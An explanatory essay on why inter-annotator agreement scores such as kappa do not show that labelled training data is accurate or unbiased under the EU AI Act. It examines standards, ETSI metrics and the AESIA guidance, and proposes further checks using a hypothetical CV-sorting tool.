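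According to the abstract, the standard includes bias that the provider and the organisation using the system do not want, judged by their own specifications. The word "includes" suggests that the full text covers more. If it did not, a provider could exclude a bias by not specifying it as unwanted. The recruiters' rejection of foreign qualifications might then not count, although Article 10 applies to bias that could harm people's rights, whether or not the provider wanted it.

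The second project is called "Quality and governance of datasets in AI". *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of European standards bodies, describes it as still being drafted. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, listed it without a number. Neither source indicates how the standard will treat labelling.

A provider that designs its labelling around a draft standard takes a risk, because a draft's status can change fairly quickly. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in February that a draft on quality management had not received enough support. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, now lists the same standard as published, under the number EN 18286:2026, while prEN 18283 remains under development.

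AESIA also names ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The full texts are for sale, but ISO publishes short descriptions. Part 1 covers terminology, part 2 a data quality model and measures, part 3 data quality management, part 4 the process for achieving data quality, and part 5 its governance. The description of part 4 includes the labelling of training data for supervised learning. These descriptions do not show what weight, if any, agreement scores have in the series.

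Following an international standard doesn't by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's. A provider can cite its use of ISO/IEC 5259 as evidence of organised work, but an authority need not presume that the provider's data complies with Article 10.

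Outsiders have few ways to find out why drafters choose a particular measure. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved, although anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. Experts' affiliations are also hard to find. According to the Commission, the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

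Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying, complained about this secrecy in July 2025. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to use its means to make standards bodies more transparent and made several suggestions.

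Her request concerns standards in general, but greater transparency would help anyone judging a rule on labels. If a standard set a minimum kappa of 0.80, the finished text might contain only the number, while the working documents might show whether the drafters had tested that value on real systems or borrowed it from content analysis.

The committee's membership offers some protection against a careless choice. The Commission reports, based on a questionnaire, that more than half of the committee's experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities or academia. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, also takes part, and its members have reason to ask which groups a label harms.

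### How ETSI arrived at a label quality of 100%

ETSI, the third of the recognised standards organisations, has published formulas that drafters could borrow. Its *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics and tests them on two public datasets. It is a technical report, so nobody has to follow it, and ETSI gives no assurance that it conforms to any law. But ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a formal specification and the formulas into standard tests, and it expects data owners to use the metrics to report on their own data.

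ETSI's definition of label quality is sound but limited. Label quality is the number of labels that match an expert-validated gold standard, divided by the number of labels assessed. In ETSI's example, an auditor checks ten labels for objects on a road. Two have the wrong class, such as "truck" for a car. A third correctly identifies a pedestrian, but its box doesn't overlap closely enough with the expert's. The other seven are correct, so label quality is 70%.

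Comparing labels with the experts' gold standard measures accuracy if the experts are right. ETSI describes this as the "agreement" of labels with the gold standard, which a hurried reader could confuse with agreement between annotators.

ETSI used this formula differently for real data about people. Its case study uses the UCI Adult dataset, which is taken from the 1994 US census and labels each person by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. ETSI notes that developers use demographic data like this to train models for hiring and credit scoring. The dataset has 32,561 training records but no gold standard for income.

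ETSI therefore checked one logical rule, that anyone with a capital gain above $50,000 should have the high-income label, even if their wages were zero. All 153 records with such a gain had the right label, and ETSI reported a result of 100% under the heading of label quality.

The check has some value because it shows that two columns of the dataset do not contradict each other in those records. Only 24% of all records have the high-income label, so a serious fault such as scrambled rows or reversed labels would almost certainly have shown up.

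But the 153 records are only about 0.5% of the data. If ETSI had drawn them at random and compared them with tax returns, finding no errors would have been fairly strong evidence, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2% of all labels were wrong. Because the rule selected the records, the result doesn't support a similar estimate for the rest of the data. The rule can also find only one kind of mistake, a high earner with a low-income label, so a dataset that labelled everyone high-income would also have scored 100%.

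ETSI accurately calls the result "Label Consistency" in the last line of the assessment, but the result appears where the reader expects the share of correct labels. ETSI later explains that true accuracy often can't be calculated for demographic data without an outside source, such as tax records. A compliance file that copied only the score would omit that explanation.

### What the ratio of 0.36 adds

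ETSI also compared how often men and women in the dataset have the high-income label.

| | Records | High-income label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 21,790 | 6,662 | 30.6% |
| Women | 10,771 | 1,179 | 10.9% |

Dividing the women's share by the men's gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.36. ETSI says people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible adverse impact, so this is a clear warning. A model that learned to predict these labels would probably predict high incomes for a far smaller share of women than of men, and a lender that used its predictions could disadvantage women.

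The ratio doesn't show whether the labels are right. Women may really have earned more than $50,000 much less often than men in 1994, in which case correct labels would produce the same ratio. But mistaken labels could also produce it. Suppose that 1,455 women with high incomes had been labeled low-income by mistake, and that none of them had a capital gain above $50,000.

| | If every label is correct | If 1,455 women are mislabelled |
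|---|---|---|
| ETSI's label quality score | 100% | 100% |
| Ratio calculated from the labels | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ratio calculated from true incomes | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 100% | 95.5% |

An auditor with both of ETSI's figures could not tell these cases apart. Both cases could lead to discrimination, but in the first the provider would have to ask whether it should use past incomes for its purpose at all, while in the second it would first have to correct the labels.

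ETSI classifies the ratio as a measure of "representation bias", so readers could also mistake it for a measure of how well the dataset represents women. Women account for 33% of the records. Deleting half of the men at random would raise their share to about 50%, but the ratio would stay at about 0.36.

ETSI does define a metric for the second case, "measurement bias", which covers systematic labelling error and requires a comparison with true or expected values. It is not among the eight metrics ETSI applied to the census data, presumably because nobody had the true incomes. The case study therefore reports a perfect score for labels without testing for the kind of label error most likely to harm one group.

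### The same substitution with sensors

ETSI's other case study concerns simulated aircraft engines and involves no annotators. It still shows how easily an internal comparison can replace an external one, even when the measured quantity is a temperature.

To assess the accuracy of one temperature sensor, ETSI took 192 readings with an average of 642.45 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It counted any reading more than three standard deviations from that average as a possible error, found none and reported 100% accuracy. If the sensor had added one degree to every reading, the average would also have risen by one degree and the score would still have been 100%. The readings would also have stayed within the 640 to 645 range that ETSI considered physically plausible.

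To check for measurement bias, ETSI compared one engine's average reading with the average for all 100 engines and found a difference of 2.5. This can reveal an unusual engine or sensor, but if all 100 sensors read too high by the same amount, the method would not detect the error. Similarly, comparing annotators with one another would not reveal a misreading they all share.

ETSI is more cautious about perfect repeatability. It notes that a sensor whose readings never vary may be stuck, and suggests requiring some minimum variation. The equivalent for labels would be to ask why annotators agree almost perfectly on a task that needs interpretation. They may have conferred, used the same language model or followed a guideline that specified the label for every hard case.

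ETSI defines reliability less carefully in the same report. It describes reliability as consistency and stability, but then says measuring it ensures that data is "accurate, reproducible, and fit for its intended use". This infers the last of the provider's four premises from the first without further evidence. ETSI's conclusion is better because it calls quality assessment "not a mechanical process but a context-aware discipline" and says that inspecting the dataset alone is not always enough.

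### How agreed criteria can repeat past bias

AESIA's non-binding guide is meant to give companies practical help until the harmonised standards are ready. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies prepare for the Act with authorities and experts.

When AESIA rearranges Article 10 into a list of tasks, it says that datasets "will be error-free", omitting the same qualification as the summaries mentioned in the previous section. This small change could encourage bad labelling decisions, although AESIA reprints the article with its full wording soon afterwards.

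AESIA also warns about annotators' cognitive biases and about widely held biases. The second warning matters most for agreement scores, because a bias that every annotator on the panel holds will not cause disagreement. Yet in AESIA's example of a system for promoting employees, data scientists label the employees after aligning their criteria with human resources.

It makes sense to align the data scientists' criteria, because they don't usually know what a company looks for in a manager and would otherwise each have to guess. But doing so also gives them all the same view of who deserves promotion, and that view comes from the department that may have helped make the earlier decisions.

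Suppose a company's human resources department considers employees ready for promotion only if they have worked full time without a break for three years, because nearly everyone the company promoted in the past had done so. Two data scientists label 1,000 employees, 200 of whom have recently taken parental leave or worked part time. Among both these 200 and the other 800, 40% would do well in a more senior job.

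The data scientists follow the rule and judge everything else correctly, except that each slips at random on 2% of employees.

| | No recent break | Recent break or part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 200 |
| Ready for promotion in fact | 320 | 80 |
| Ready according to the agreed criteria | 320 | 0 |

The annotators agree on about 96% of the employees, with a kappa of 0.91. But apart from occasional slips, their labels exclude all 80 suitable people in the smaller group. If most of these people are women, a system trained on the labels will probably recommend fewer women for promotion, even if its training data doesn't record sex.

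An employee representative who labelled the same people without attending the meeting might have disagreed about those with a recent break, and the provider would then have known which labels to check. If the representative had first been asked to adopt the criteria, the provider would have lost that warning.

AESIA presents its examples as illustrations and tells each organisation to choose measures that suit its own system, so the promotion example does not establish that AESIA would accept a kappa of 0.91 as evidence of fairness. But the procedure in the example could produce such a kappa from biased criteria, and a company in a hurry may copy the procedure and overlook the warning.

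### Which misreadings are documented

The risks for regulators differ in how much evidence there is for them. Some already appear in official texts, while others are only foreseeable.

| Misreading | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entering consistency where accuracy is asked for | Documented | ETSI reports a logical check on 153 records under label quality |
| Applying one cut-off to every task | Foreseeable for agreement scores | Researchers already do this with 0.67 and 0.80 |
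| Reporting one pooled score | Documented in an example | ETSI gives a single label quality figure for all types of object |
| Taking expert consensus as truth | Partly documented | ETSI equates the gold standard with what experts have validated |
| Keeping no record of who the annotators were | Foreseeable | ETSI's formulas for label quality and traceability do not ask for it |

"Documented" here means that a published text contains the misreading or the step that leads to it. No authority is known to have approved poor data under the AI Act for any of these reasons, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply.

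A universal cut-off is foreseeable partly because a threshold for another measure has already spread beyond its original use. The 0.8 threshold for disparate impact comes from American guidelines on employee selection, published in 1978, where it is a rule of thumb for comparing the rates at which employers select people from different groups. ETSI applies it to income labels in a census. A minimum kappa could similarly spread from studies where it was a reasonable guide to systems for which nobody has tested it.

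Pooling is harmless if labels are about equally accurate for every group and type of item. In ETSI's road example, the overall figure of 70% combines 75% correct labels for cars with 50% for trucks. Ten labels are too few to draw conclusions from, but the same calculation on 10,000 labels could hide a serious problem with the truck labels. For data about people, it could hide a group whose labels are often wrong. Calculating agreement separately for each group would not solve this. In the example of the misread dialect phrase, kappa was higher for the group whose posts the annotators misread.

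Expert consensus is a better substitute for truth on some questions than on others. Experts can tell a bus from a truck, and ETSI's definition works well for such labels. The knee X-rays in "Cases in which annotators agreed and the labels misled" are harder, because experienced readers agreed on grades that apparently missed some of the damage behind patients' pain. Under ETSI's formula, another radiologist who repeated those grades would have received a perfect score. The formula also doesn't cover items on which the experts themselves disagreed.

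Missing annotator records are easy to overlook because a dataset's other documentation can be excellent. ETSI's example of traceability covers whether a company has documented the source system, how it transformed the data and the log of changes. A dataset could score 100% on all of these even if nobody could find out whether the panel included any speakers of the dialect it was judging. Recording annotators' backgrounds raises privacy problems, but a provider could at least record how it recruited them and what they knew about the subject.

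### What authorities outside the EU ask for

Official texts elsewhere also differ in whether they call for consistency, correctness or a description of the process. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries published in 2024, are voluntary and fairly general. They recommend that developers manage the quality of their data, because training data can contain bias, and check systems for unfair results. This avoids giving too much weight to one statistic, but it leaves companies to decide how to check labels.

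China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI services are more specific. They require providers that label data to write clear and workable labelling rules, train annotators, assess the quality of the labelling and check a sample for correctness. A correctness check is better than an agreement score if the reviewers can recognise errors that the annotators shared. But the labelling rules must comply with the measures, which include political requirements for content, and a reviewer who checks labels against those rules can find where annotators misapplied them but not whether the rules are at fault.

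The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to treating agreement as one part of a larger record. Its 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI recommends that manufacturers describe the annotators' expertise and instructions, and the methods for assessing label consistency and resolving disagreements. With this information, an FDA reviewer could ask whether three radiologists agreed because the images were clear or because they had all trained at the same hospital.

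The FDA also distinguishes between the sources of a reference label. Its older guidance on software that helps radiologists find disease allows the reference to come from clinicians' readings, a biopsy or a later examination. A biopsy can show that every radiologist on a panel missed the same tumour, which more readings of the same image by people with the same training could not reliably do.

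## What evidence would show that labelled data is fit for purpose

Few labels have a reference as independent as a biopsy, but a provider can usually find some evidence from outside the original panel.

The CV-sorting tool from "What the EU AI Act requires of labelled data" shows what such evidence adds. It learns to rank job applicants from three recruiters' labels for 1,000 CVs. The recruiters' kappa was 0.84, but all three rejected 60 suitable candidates among the 100 with foreign qualifications. Suppose they were right about the other 40, accepting 10 and rejecting 30.

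An assessor is anyone who reviews the provider's file, for the company or for an authority. If the file contains only the kappa, the assessor learns that these three people usually gave the same label, but not who they were, whether they conferred, what they took "suitable" to mean or whether any label was right. The next table shows what seven additions to the file could reveal. For comparison, the original labelling took 3,000 judgments.

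| Addition to the file | What the assessor learns about the CV tool | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a second panel with different experience | The second panel accepts 70 of the 100 candidates with foreign qualifications, while the first accepted ten | 600 judgments |
| The same recruiters' labels some weeks later | About 30 of the 120 split decisions were slips, and about 90 reflect settled differences of opinion | 600 judgments |
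| Results of a work test | Rejected candidates with foreign qualifications do as well as accepted candidates | 100 tests |
| An expert's recheck, with error rates by group | The final labels are wrong for 60% of candidates with foreign qualifications and for few or none of the others | 200 judgments |
| Pairs of CVs that differ in one detail | Changing only the country of the degree often turns an acceptance into a rejection | 200 judgments |
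| A review of the definition of "suitable" | The guidelines do not mention foreign qualifications | A few meetings |
| Individual labels, guidelines and facts about the recruiters | None of the three had worked with foreign qualifications | Little, if the company kept records |

### A second panel recruited differently

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose having a second group label the same items and measuring agreement only between people from different groups. Their score, cross-kappa, is

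κₓ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement over all pairs made up of one annotator from each panel. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated by comparing labels across all items instead of only within the same item.

The method was tested on about four million judgments of facial expressions. Crowdworkers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos using the same platform and form.

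| Emotion | Panels compared | Kappa within each panel | Cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 |

For sadness, annotators agreed almost as well with the other city as with their own. For contentment, each panel had reasonable internal agreement, but the two panels agreed no more than they would by chance. Cross-kappa was also low for awe, but because annotators in each city hardly agreed among themselves. Wong and colleagues separate these cases by dividing cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two internal kappas. The result is 0.91 for sadness, 0.69 for awe and −0.06 for contentment.

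The internal scores also varied widely by city. Kappa for "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, so a provider that needed a high score could have got one by recruiting annotators in Kuala Lumpur instead.

For the CV tool, the second panel should include recruiters who have hired people trained abroad. Suppose each panel is unanimous on the 100 CVs with foreign qualifications, but the two panels disagree with each other on 60 of them. Chance alone would produce disagreement on 66%, so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.60/0.66, or 0.09. If the second panel labelled all 1,000 CVs and judged the other 900 much as the first panel did, the overall cross-kappa would be about 0.72, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The provider therefore needs to report the comparison separately for groups that the labels might harm.

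Splitting one panel in half is cheaper, but it can miss errors that annotators share. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, reports a score calculated by randomly dividing the labels for each text into two sets, checking whether both sets gave the same result, and repeating this 1,000 times. Such a score tends to rise with more annotators because random slips cancel out. But both halves come from the same pool of people, so a misreading common in that pool would appear in both.

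A second panel can reveal a mistake that only the first panel makes, but a difference between panels, such as the one Narayanan found, does not show which is right. If the panels agree, they may still share an error. Wong and colleagues suggest having a second panel of trusted annotators relabel a random subset. If the original annotators agree with one another far more than the trusted ones do, they may have colluded or followed overly simple guidelines.

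### The same annotator asked again

A recruiter who overlooked a line on a CV will probably notice it next time, whereas one who objects to career breaks will probably reject the same people again. Having annotators relabel some items without seeing their earlier answers therefore helps to separate slips from settled opinions. Suppose two annotators judge an item afresh each time, and they call it suitable with probabilities p and q. Then

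average agreement with themselves − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

The difference is zero if the annotators are equally likely to accept the item, and it grows as their settled views diverge.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four language tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The workers agreed with one another on 66.7% of labels and with themselves on 74.2%. If they judged each item afresh both times, their own inconsistency accounts for about three quarters of their disagreement with one another (25.8 of 33.3 percentage points). That share may not apply elsewhere, because the study was small and used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

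When annotators label the same items twice to measure self-agreement, the interval between the two rounds matters because they may remember their answers. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers on language technology that reported self-agreement. Of these, 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items in the same session. Two studies that compared intervals found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

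Annotators can also change how they work between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. This should not happen if nothing changes between rounds, so the annotators had probably come to understand the scale differently or worked more carefully, and an assessor could not detect either change from the 0.68 alone.

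Repeat labelling cannot reveal an error that the annotator makes every time. The three recruiters who rejected 60 suitable candidates, for example, would presumably reject them again. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports a repeat-labelling test on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, all labelled by one person. It compares 286 pairs of decisions on wording that recurred weeks or months apart, and at least 99% of them matched for each kind of label. The paper rightly adds that this does not show a second annotator would have agreed, and that repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

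For the CV tool, the company should have the 120 split CVs labelled again, along with about 80 unanimous ones. If it relabelled only the split CVs, some disagreements would disappear just because annotators did not repeat their original slips, and the second round could look better than it was.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores each annotator's reliability by combining their self-agreement with their agreement with other annotators. The user chooses how to weight the two. If agreement with others counts heavily, a recruiter who correctly recognises foreign qualifications could score worse than colleagues who all miss them.

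### Outcomes and independent measurements

An outcome can show that a label was wrong even if every possible panel would have agreed on it. The obvious outcome for the CV tool is how well people do the job. If the company hires only candidates labelled suitable, though, it can learn how many of them perform badly, but not how many rejected candidates would have performed well. The 60 wrongly rejected candidates would be missing from its results.

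A work test avoids this problem because it does not depend on how recruiters read a CV. The company could invite 100 candidates, including some whom all the recruiters rejected, to do a short task from the job. People who have not seen the CVs or the labels would grade the results. This costs more than relabelling CVs, and a short task covers only part of a job. There may also be an official source for part of the question, such as an office that decides whether a foreign degree is equivalent to a domestic one.

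Even a small number of such results can be useful, as Albert and Dodd found for diagnostic tests. The company should choose candidates for the test at random within each group and include those on whom the recruiters all agreed, because these cases include the recruiters' shared mistakes.

The outcome also has to match what the labels are supposed to measure. Harvey and colleagues describe Catanzariti's interviews with people who labelled emotions in videos of faces. The labels were meant to capture detailed emotional states at particular moments, but practitioners judged them by whether a model could predict something much broader, such as whether a person was generally sad. For the CV tool, managers' performance ratings might reflect the same prejudices as the recruiters' labels. Harvey and colleagues recommend stating clearly in advance what the labels should predict, which also prevents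 a provider from trying several outcomes and reporting the most flattering one.

For systems used in education, Thomas and colleagues would go further and ask whether students learn more with a system trained on the labels than with a reasonable alternative. The equivalent for the CV tool would be a trial comparing the people it recommends with people chosen in another way. Such a trial tests the whole system, so a poor result might be due to the model rather than its labels.

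### Error rates by group and paired items

The cheapest way to find the 60 wrong rejections is to have an expert recheck final labels and count the errors in each group. The expert should not see the original labels, and should be able to mark a CV as defensible under either label.

A simple random sample of 200 CVs would include only about 20 with foreign qualifications. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around their error rate of 60% would run from about 39% to 78%. The company would do better to check all 100 CVs with foreign qualifications and a random 100 of the others. If the expert found no errors among the others, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of them were wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, it would have to weight the two groups by their real sizes. Otherwise, the 60 errors in 200 CVs would suggest a rate of 30%, when the true rate is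 6%.

Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances should also be counted separately. The labels are wrong for 60% of candidates with foreign qualifications, but the company rejected 86% of the suitable ones (60 of 70). The 86% figure better describes the harm to these applicants.

The check depends on the expert, who may share the recruiters' assumptions. It may also require sensitive data about candidates, which Article 4a of the AI Act allows only under strict conditions. Harvey and colleagues mention automated methods, such as "confident learning", that pick out probable label errors for people to examine. These reduce the work, but they typically flag labels that conflict with patterns a model has learned. If annotators rejected nearly everyone with a foreign degree, the model would probably learn that pattern, and these methods would then be unlikely to flag the rejections.

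Paired items test whether one detail changes the label. The company copies 100 CVs with domestic degrees, changing only the degree to an equivalent foreign one. Different recruiters label the two versions, so that nobody sees both. Suppose only the domestic version is accepted in 43 pairs and only the foreign version in four. If recruiters were merely inconsistent, the two numbers should be similar. The difference, 39, is therefore a good estimate of how many fewer CVs were accepted because the degree was foreign. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending them matched applications under different names.

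Names are fairly easy to change, though a name can suggest class or age as well as ethnic origin. Skin tone is harder to change, because editing a photograph can also alter how well lit the face looks. Dialect may be the hardest, since two sentences seldom differ only in dialect. Harvey and two colleagues examined a crowdsourced collection of tweets in African American English and "Standard" American English, and found enough problems that they decided not to use it.

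A paired test can detect only the biases that somebody thinks to test for. It also can't identify which existing labels are wrong, because it measures only how recruiters judge the test CVs. But it works without anyone knowing which candidates are suitable, because two equivalent CVs should get the same label, whatever that label is. The company can run the same pairs through the finished tool at almost no cost.

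### Definitions and records

Reviewing the definition of "suitable" can prevent errors before anyone labels a CV. The company would show the definition to people who do the job, a specialist in foreign qualifications and applicants who trained abroad, and ask whom it would wrongly exclude. These reviewers could spot a bad rule that every recruiter would have followed, such as accepting only domestic certificates. The review would not test whether recruiters apply the definition correctly.

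Reviewers should be chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and formal expertise is not always enough. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by Patton and colleagues on images that young people involved with gangs in Chicago had posted on Twitter. Trained graduate students in social work labelled the images very differently from people with ties to the community, who knew the local language and the gangs' activities. Expertise can also cause errors. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a medical relation when it did not, because they already knew the relation was true.

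Teams can record such choices in several formats. Datasheets for Datasets, by Gebru and colleagues, is a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling and uses. Data Statements, by Bender and Friedman, covers language data and includes descriptions of the people who produced and labelled the texts. CrowdWorkSheets, which focuses on crowdsourced labelling, covers how a team formulates the task, selects annotators, chooses a platform, analyses the labels, and releases and maintains the dataset.

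These documents help other people find errors, especially if the provider also releases each annotator's labels, but they do not reveal errors by themselves. Narayanan could compare SummEval's two panels only because one copy of the dataset kept their ratings separate, whereas another contains only average scores.

### How to read high and low agreement

An assessor should interpret an agreement score differently depending on the kind of label. The next table compares a factual label with one that depends on values.

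| Label | If agreement is high | If agreement is low |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds a nursing licence" | The annotators probably read the CVs carefully. Check a sample against the official register in case they share a mistake. | The instructions, the CVs or the work are at fault. Find out which before using the labels. |
| "Would lead a team well" | The annotators applied similar standards. Ask who chose those standards and whether a different panel would share them. | The disagreement may be legitimate. Ask for repeat labels, and ask how the tool turns split opinions into a ranking. |

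"Suitable" combines both kinds of label. The company could ask recruiters separately whether a candidate has the required qualifications and how promising the candidate seems. An assessor could then expect high agreement and a low error rate on the qualifications without requiring agreement on the candidate's promise.

The type of task does not always predict how much annotators will disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues expected more subjective disagreement about offensive language and sentiment than about two supposedly objective language tasks, but did not find it. People agreed less about whether one sentence follows from another (58.6%) than about whether a post is offensive (68.3%).

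Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed considering agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency with their own labels. Low agreement between annotators who are each consistent suggests real differences of perspective, while low agreement on both measures suggests ambiguous items or poor work. To test this, two researchers judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, so they hardly agreed on some tasks, and their judgments did not explain the annotators' agreement rates. An assessor can use the scheme to decide what to ask next, but not yet to classify a dataset.

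*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how several checks can make a low agreement score easier to interpret. Annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. For similarity of meaning, alpha was only 0.33. But when annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. The study also included pairs of identical answers to catch inattentive annotators. The stable ratings make carelessness a less likely explanation for the low alpha, although a one-point change is not trivial on a five-point scale.

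Thomas and colleagues likewise argue that a suitable threshold depends on the task. They cite a method for observing students' behaviour and emotions in which trainees earn certification once they reach a kappa of 0.6 with a trainer. They expect a higher kappa for direct observations.

### What the metric library for medical data leaves out

Some researchers are trying to make such evidence more systematic. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, reviewed 62 studies and proposed 15 dimensions of data quality, which they hope regulators will use when approving medical AI. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, then took a revised version of the framework and collected 60 metrics for the dimensions they could mostly measure with numbers. Each metric has a card that explains its formula, uses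 and pitfalls, and decision trees help users choose between metrics. The researchers present this collection partly as a way to help companies comply with the AI Act.

The library handles measuring instruments better than it handles annotators. The first question in the decision tree for measurement accuracy is whether the true values are known. The tree for label noise starts with the number of annotators, then leads to kappa and other comparisons between annotators. According to the card for random instrument error, that metric cannot detect systematic bias. The card for Cohen's kappa includes warnings about rare categories and the choice of context, but not about errors that both annotators share.

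Becker and colleagues tried their method on 21,837 heart recordings but could not measure label noise, because most recordings had labels from only one annotator. They acknowledge this gap and call for further work on it. An obvious improvement would be to add a question to the tree about whether an independent diagnosis exists for at least a sample of patients.

Becker and colleagues also set no thresholds, and doubt that fixed ones can apply across uses. One of their own results shows why this is sensible. The patients' ages had a range of 298 years because the dataset's creators had recorded the oldest patients as 300 to protect their privacy. An automatic pass mark could not take this into account, although the reason would be clear to anyone who looked at the data. The researchers nevertheless suggest that future work could combine metrics into a traffic light or a grade like those on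 food packaging. Such a grade would be easy to communicate, but a good result for completeness could hide the fact that nobody had checked the labels.

### Cost, privacy and missing references

The checks on the CV tool would require 1,600 extra judgments and 100 work tests, which is a lot for a small company. The company could start with the expert's recheck of 200 CVs, which adds about 7% to the original 3,000 judgments and finds the most serious error. It could also spend less on measuring agreement and more on checking validity. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that once annotators have established their agreement on shared items, they may label separate items to save time and money. If the three recruiters all labelled 300 CVs and divided the other 700 between them, they would make 1,600 judgments instead of 3,000. The money saved on those 1,400 judgments would pay for most of the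 extra checks. The drawback is that no majority vote would correct individual slips on the 700 CVs.

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing details about annotators, especially for small panels. If a company published the ages, nationalities and ethnic origins of a panel of three recruiters, their colleagues would recognise them. Replacing names with codes helps with simple labels but is less safe for written answers, which can reveal who wrote them. Harvey and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues, who could predict which annotator had written particular examples in several language datasets.

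The provider can often disclose something less personal. Díaz and colleagues point out that relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines. For the CV tool, a recruiter's experience with foreign qualifications matters more than their birthplace. The provider could publish a summary of the panel's experience and give individual labels only to an assessor bound by confidentiality.

For some concepts, there is no unbiased reference to compare labels with. There is no record of who would lead a team well, for example, and managers' opinions may contain the bias in question. Wong and colleagues designed cross-kappa partly for such cases, because it doesn't assume that a correct answer exists. The company could also train the tool separately on each panel's labels and count how many applicants enter or leave the top 50. If many do, the ranking depends heavily on which panel's labels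 are used, and the company should have to justify its choice of panel. Being unable to do so would be a good reason not to rank people by that label.

A provider could make any of these checks easy to pass, for example by recruiting its second panel from the same agency, testing pairs of CVs that differ only in some harmless detail, or hiring the author of the guidelines as its independent expert. To make this harder, the assessor could choose the sample and the groups to compare. The provider could also state before each check which result would make it change the labels, and report afterwards what it changed. If a file lists seven checks and no corrections, the data may be excellent, but the assessor should ask how hard the checks were to pass.

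### What agreement scores are still good for

Agreement is still worth measuring. Wong and colleagues note that several of the most widely used datasets never reported it, and that teams have replaced it with worse measures, such as accuracy against the annotators' own consensus. They call agreement "still our best bet for ensuring data reliability".

Annotator agreement is particularly good at finding careless work. In the CV example, two recruiters agree on about 92% of CVs, or 46 out of 50. Somebody who clicked at random would agree with each of them on only about 25 out of 50. The company could notice this within a day, without knowing any of the correct labels. To find careless workers, it should compare each pair of annotators, because an overall average could hide one bad worker in a large panel.

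Measuring agreement is also a cheap way to find unclear guidelines. If recruiters agree on most CVs but not on those with career breaks, the company knows which rule to discuss before it pays for thousands more labels. Neither use requires a high final score. A low score on an early batch may be more useful than a high one if the company investigates why.

An agreement score is more useful to an assessor who also knows how the annotators worked. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other. Kappa was 0.33 lower for tweets with more than a day between the first and last label. This may be a difference in quality, as the title suggests, because people who spread their work over weeks may have been less careful. It may also arise because people who label the same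 tweet in the same minute are talking to each other. Time stamps are easy to keep, and an assessor could use them to decide when to ask whether the annotators worked independently.
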